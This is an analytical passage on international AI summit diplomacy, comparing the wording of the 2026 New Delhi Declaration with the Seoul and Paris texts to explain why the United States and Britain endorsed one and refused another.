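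The United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi text, as did China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. China's support for the Paris Statement was therefore probably not a sufficient reason for the American refusal, even though relations between the two countries were strained at the Paris summit. Worldcrunch reports that JD Vance left the official dinner there just before the Chinese vice premier spoke. Of the six Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list, all but Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi text.

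The Declaration has a preamble, a conclusion and seven short sections, one for each of the summit's "chakras", or pillars. In most sections the signatories explain why a subject matters and then "take note" of an initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a network of scientific institutions. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) mentions criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

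The table compares its wording with the leaders' texts from Seoul and Paris.

| Subject | Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Paris Statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | "inclusive AI ecosystems" | "inclusive approach", and the title | No mention, but "all sections of society" |
| Gender | "gender diversity" | "gender equality" | No mention |
| Environment | "environmentally sustainable development" | "sustainable AI systems" | "energy efficient AI systems" |
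| SDGs | Yes | Yes | No, but "shared developmental aspirations" |
| UN | "the UN and its bodies" | Several bodies, two of them new | No mention |
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | No mention |
| Safety | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Open AI | No mention | "open AI models" | "Open-source AI applications" |
| National control | No mention | "in compliance with countries frameworks" | "respecting national sovereignty" |
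| Participation | "multi-stakeholder collaboration" | "multi-stakeholder" approach | "multistakeholder engagement" |

### Access instead of inclusion

The New Delhi signatories did not use "inclusive", "diversity", "equity", "gender" or "women", but they kept wider access to AI, which seems to have been the main aim behind "inclusive" in Paris. They recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable and available, so that all countries can develop and use the technology. This shared aim may explain why Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes a text built on "inclusive, human-centric AI development", although neither adjective is in it.

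The United States was willing to promote access to AI. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the American delegation, said that developing countries were falling behind and announced new channels of American finance to help them buy AI systems. But he also attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". An administration that funds access and condemns equity could well object to the word "inclusive" while sharing much of the aim behind it. This supports the view that the objection to "inclusive" in Paris was to the word itself.

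The hosts also still considered gender relevant. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), the Indian government released collections of AI case studies at the summit on six subjects, including gender. But the text that governments had to endorse does not mention gender.

### Energy, the SDGs and the UN

The sentence on energy is the most surprising one for the United States to have accepted. The signatories recognised "the growing demands of AI on energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stressed the importance of energy-efficient systems. A year earlier, the United States had reportedly made it a condition that the Paris text not mention AI's environmental impacts. The new sentence comes close to mentioning them, but the signatories avoided the words "environment", "climate" and "sustainable". Efficiency also appeals to a government worried about its electricity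 supply. MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, connects the passage to a July 2025 warning from the US Energy Department that power grids could not meet the demand from data centres.

The SDGs are missing, as one would expect after the United States had publicly denounced them in March 2025.

The text also does not mention the UN, except in the list of endorsers, which includes the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It omits the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, whose members the General Assembly had appointed a week before the summit. It also omits António Guterres's proposal, made in his opening remarks, for a $3 billion global AI fund. The word "governance" does not appear. The signatories instead promised to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives".

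Officials still described the text in their own ways. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presents the endorsement as part of the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Kratsios had just told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global AI governance.

India more likely left the UN out to get as many endorsements as possible than because of its own views. The Wire reported that at the Paris summit Narendra Modi had called for "governance and standards" to manage the risks of AI. India also sent a junior foreign minister to the first session of the UN's Dialogue in July 2026. *India at UN's First AI Governance Dialogue* (2026) quotes its foreign ministry as calling the meeting "a unique opportunity to advance international governance of artificial intelligence". But India probably knew that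 the United States would not endorse a statement that referred to the UN's new bodies.

### "Secure" instead of "safe"

The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk". It refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and to "industry-led voluntary measures", a phrase that MeriTalk considers close to the Trump administration's position.

The US administration still used the word "safe". Its April 2025 guidance to federal agencies, Brookings notes, gave priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". But it had renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain had put "Security" in the name of its own institute. By 2026 both governments had reasons to prefer "secure", but it is unclear whether either asked for the word.

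### Openness and sovereignty

The signatories accepted open-source applications "where appropriate", a qualification much like the one in the Paris statement about countries' own rules. Kratsios also praised American open-source models at the summit for being adaptable to local languages "without embedded political orthodoxies".

The promise to respect "national sovereignty" probably helped win American support, since Kratsios urged governments not to sacrifice their "national self-determination". Other governments wanted sovereignty for a different purpose. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron told the summit that France and India did not want to depend on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model. Both men could endorse the same phrase, even though Kratsios wanted countries to build their sovereign systems out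 of American parts.

### What the drafts and working titles reveal

The public drafts from New Delhi reveal no more about the bargaining than those from Paris. On 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders met, the Council of the EU sent EU delegations a "revised" text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It differs from the adopted version only in small errors that were later corrected, such as "complimentarily" for "complementarity", and in blanks left for the endorsers. The Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) followed on 13 February with the same wording.

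Any real bargaining must therefore have happened earlier. The EU began its own discussions in mid-January, according to a register entry for the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). No version from before 10 February seems to be public. India published the Declaration a day later than expected and said it wanted as many signatories as possible, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. This explanation is believable because the wording did not change during the delay.

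The names of the summit's working groups are more revealing than the drafts. India organised the preparations in seven groups, which a report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, lists. Five of the names survive almost unchanged as section headings in the Declaration. The other two changed:

- "Inclusion for social empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment".
- "Safe and trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI".

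The two names that changed were the only ones that contained "inclusion" or "safe". Before the summit, the Atlantic Council was still calling the second pillar "Safe and Trusted AI". The pillar's co-chair, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, still used that title after the summit, in a Carnegie Endowment interview where he disputed the idea that India had moved away from safety. The summit's official theme was "Shaping AI for Humanity, Inclusive Growth, and Sustainability" (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). The Declaration contains none of the distinctive words in the second half of that theme.

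DGA Group, a consultancy, writes that some provisions of the text that governments would sign "appear to have been softened under external pressure". It cites the absence of "inclusivity", which was central to Modi's speech, and the renaming of a proposed "AI Safety Commons" as the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. It gives no source for this and does not name the government responsible.

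The United States seems most likely to have asked for the changes, because its officials had attacked this vocabulary for a year. The EU could also have asked for some, since DGA Group reports that it withheld support from some of the summit's initiatives because it thought they duplicated UN mechanisms. Or India may have removed words without being asked, because it expected the United States to object. There is no report of Britain requesting a change.

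### What the comparison can rule out

The Paris and New Delhi texts both use the words "trustworthy" and "secure", and both mention multistakeholder participation, international cooperation, support for open AI and AI's energy use. The Trump administration signed the New Delhi text, so none of this wording alone was enough to stop it from signing, at least by 2026.

Applying this to February 2025 assumes that the administration did not become more tolerant in the meantime. That assumption is safe for international cooperation. CSIS observes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance when they declined to sign in Paris, so their position had hardened by 2026. The assumption is weaker for open models and energy, because the administration published its support for open models in July 2025 and became more concerned about power supply that year.

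A phrase that is in the Paris statement but not in the New Delhi text may be one that drew an objection, but its absence does not prove this. Consumer protection, intellectual property, market concentration and information integrity are also missing from the New Delhi text, and nobody has reported that the United States objected to any of them in Paris. The New Delhi text follows seven pillars, and some subjects may have been left out because they fitted none of them. The case is stronger for "inclusive" and "sustainable". Both were in the Paris title, the press had linked both to American unease, and neither is in the New Delhi text, although closely related words were in the summit's theme.

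### The argument that wording was not the real reason

Sceptics can argue that this focus on wording is misplaced, because the Paris Statement was non-binding and mostly milder than what the United States had accepted in Seoul. In New Delhi, Kratsios told governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic", and the US government then endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments. Factors other than the text must have influenced the US decisions, and several circumstances had changed between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

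**The host and its relations with Washington.** Vance used the Paris summit to criticise European regulation, and refusing to sign fitted that message. In New Delhi the United States was trying to win over India, and refusing to sign its declaration would have hurt that effort. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI. The United States and India also announced a partnership in which, according to The Asia Group, both promised regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. Nolan thought relations had warmed significantly after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil.

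Trump had been in office for 17 days when the EU's governments approved the Paris text. By the New Delhi summit, his officials had been at work for 13 months and had published a detailed AI plan, so they had time to ask for changes before that summit's text was settled.

In February 2025 the new administration wanted to show that American policy had changed, and publicly refusing to sign showed this more clearly than signing with reservations would have. Kratsios recalled in New Delhi that Vance had gone to Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". By 2026 the organisers had themselves shifted their focus towards opportunity, though Kratsios suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic.

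These explanations are plausible, and the last may be the most important. But if the administration had already decided to refuse, it is odd that its negotiators reportedly asked for particular words to be removed, unless they expected France to say no. The United States has also rejected a text over its wording when little else was at stake, as when it cast the only vote against the International Day of Hope.

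The larger problem for the sceptics is that the text changed as well as the circumstances. The 2026 Declaration left out nearly every phrase that the press had linked to American objections in Paris: "inclusive", "sustainable", the environment, the UN and "international frameworks". If Washington would have signed whatever India offered, the organisers had little reason to rename two of their own pillars. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that the breadth of support was "by design", because the Declaration consists of playbooks and principles that create no hard expectations. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Paris Statement created hardly any hard expectations either. Brookings reads the endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. That reading is sensible, but the text also had to avoid certain words.

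An acceptable text was probably necessary for an American signature but not sufficient. Two summits are not enough to prove this, because the host, the timing and the wording all changed together. The administration still cares about how such texts are phrased. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June the administration unveiled its own Declaration on AI Opportunity, which a State Department official introduced by saying that governments should not view AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

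### Britain's two decisions

The argument that wording does not explain the refusal is much stronger for Britain. A year after complaining about the Paris text's treatment of governance and national security, the same Labour government endorsed the New Delhi text, which has nothing on governance. It includes a reference to "the importance of security in AI systems", but that most naturally means protecting the systems from attack, and there is no mention of weapons, cybercrime or terrorism. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that national security risks were among those discussed urgently in the corridors that "didn't make it to the official outcome". The text also has no mention of the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had supported and Yoshua Bengio presented at the summit.

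Britain can still defend its consistency on governance, because the 2026 text names no bodies and so cannot be unclear about how they fit together. Its consistency on national security is harder to defend. Either Britain had lowered its standards by 2026, or the gap on national security was not serious enough by itself to prevent a signature in 2025. Britain does not appear to have explained why it endorsed the 2026 text.

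A wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions. Britain has made the same choice as the United States at all four summits, signing in 2023, 2024 and 2026 and refusing in 2025. But it does not always follow the United States. A week before the New Delhi summit, it declined to join the American vote against the UN's scientific panel. Britain may have signed in New Delhi because refusing would have left it almost alone among its allies, whereas in Paris the United States also refused.
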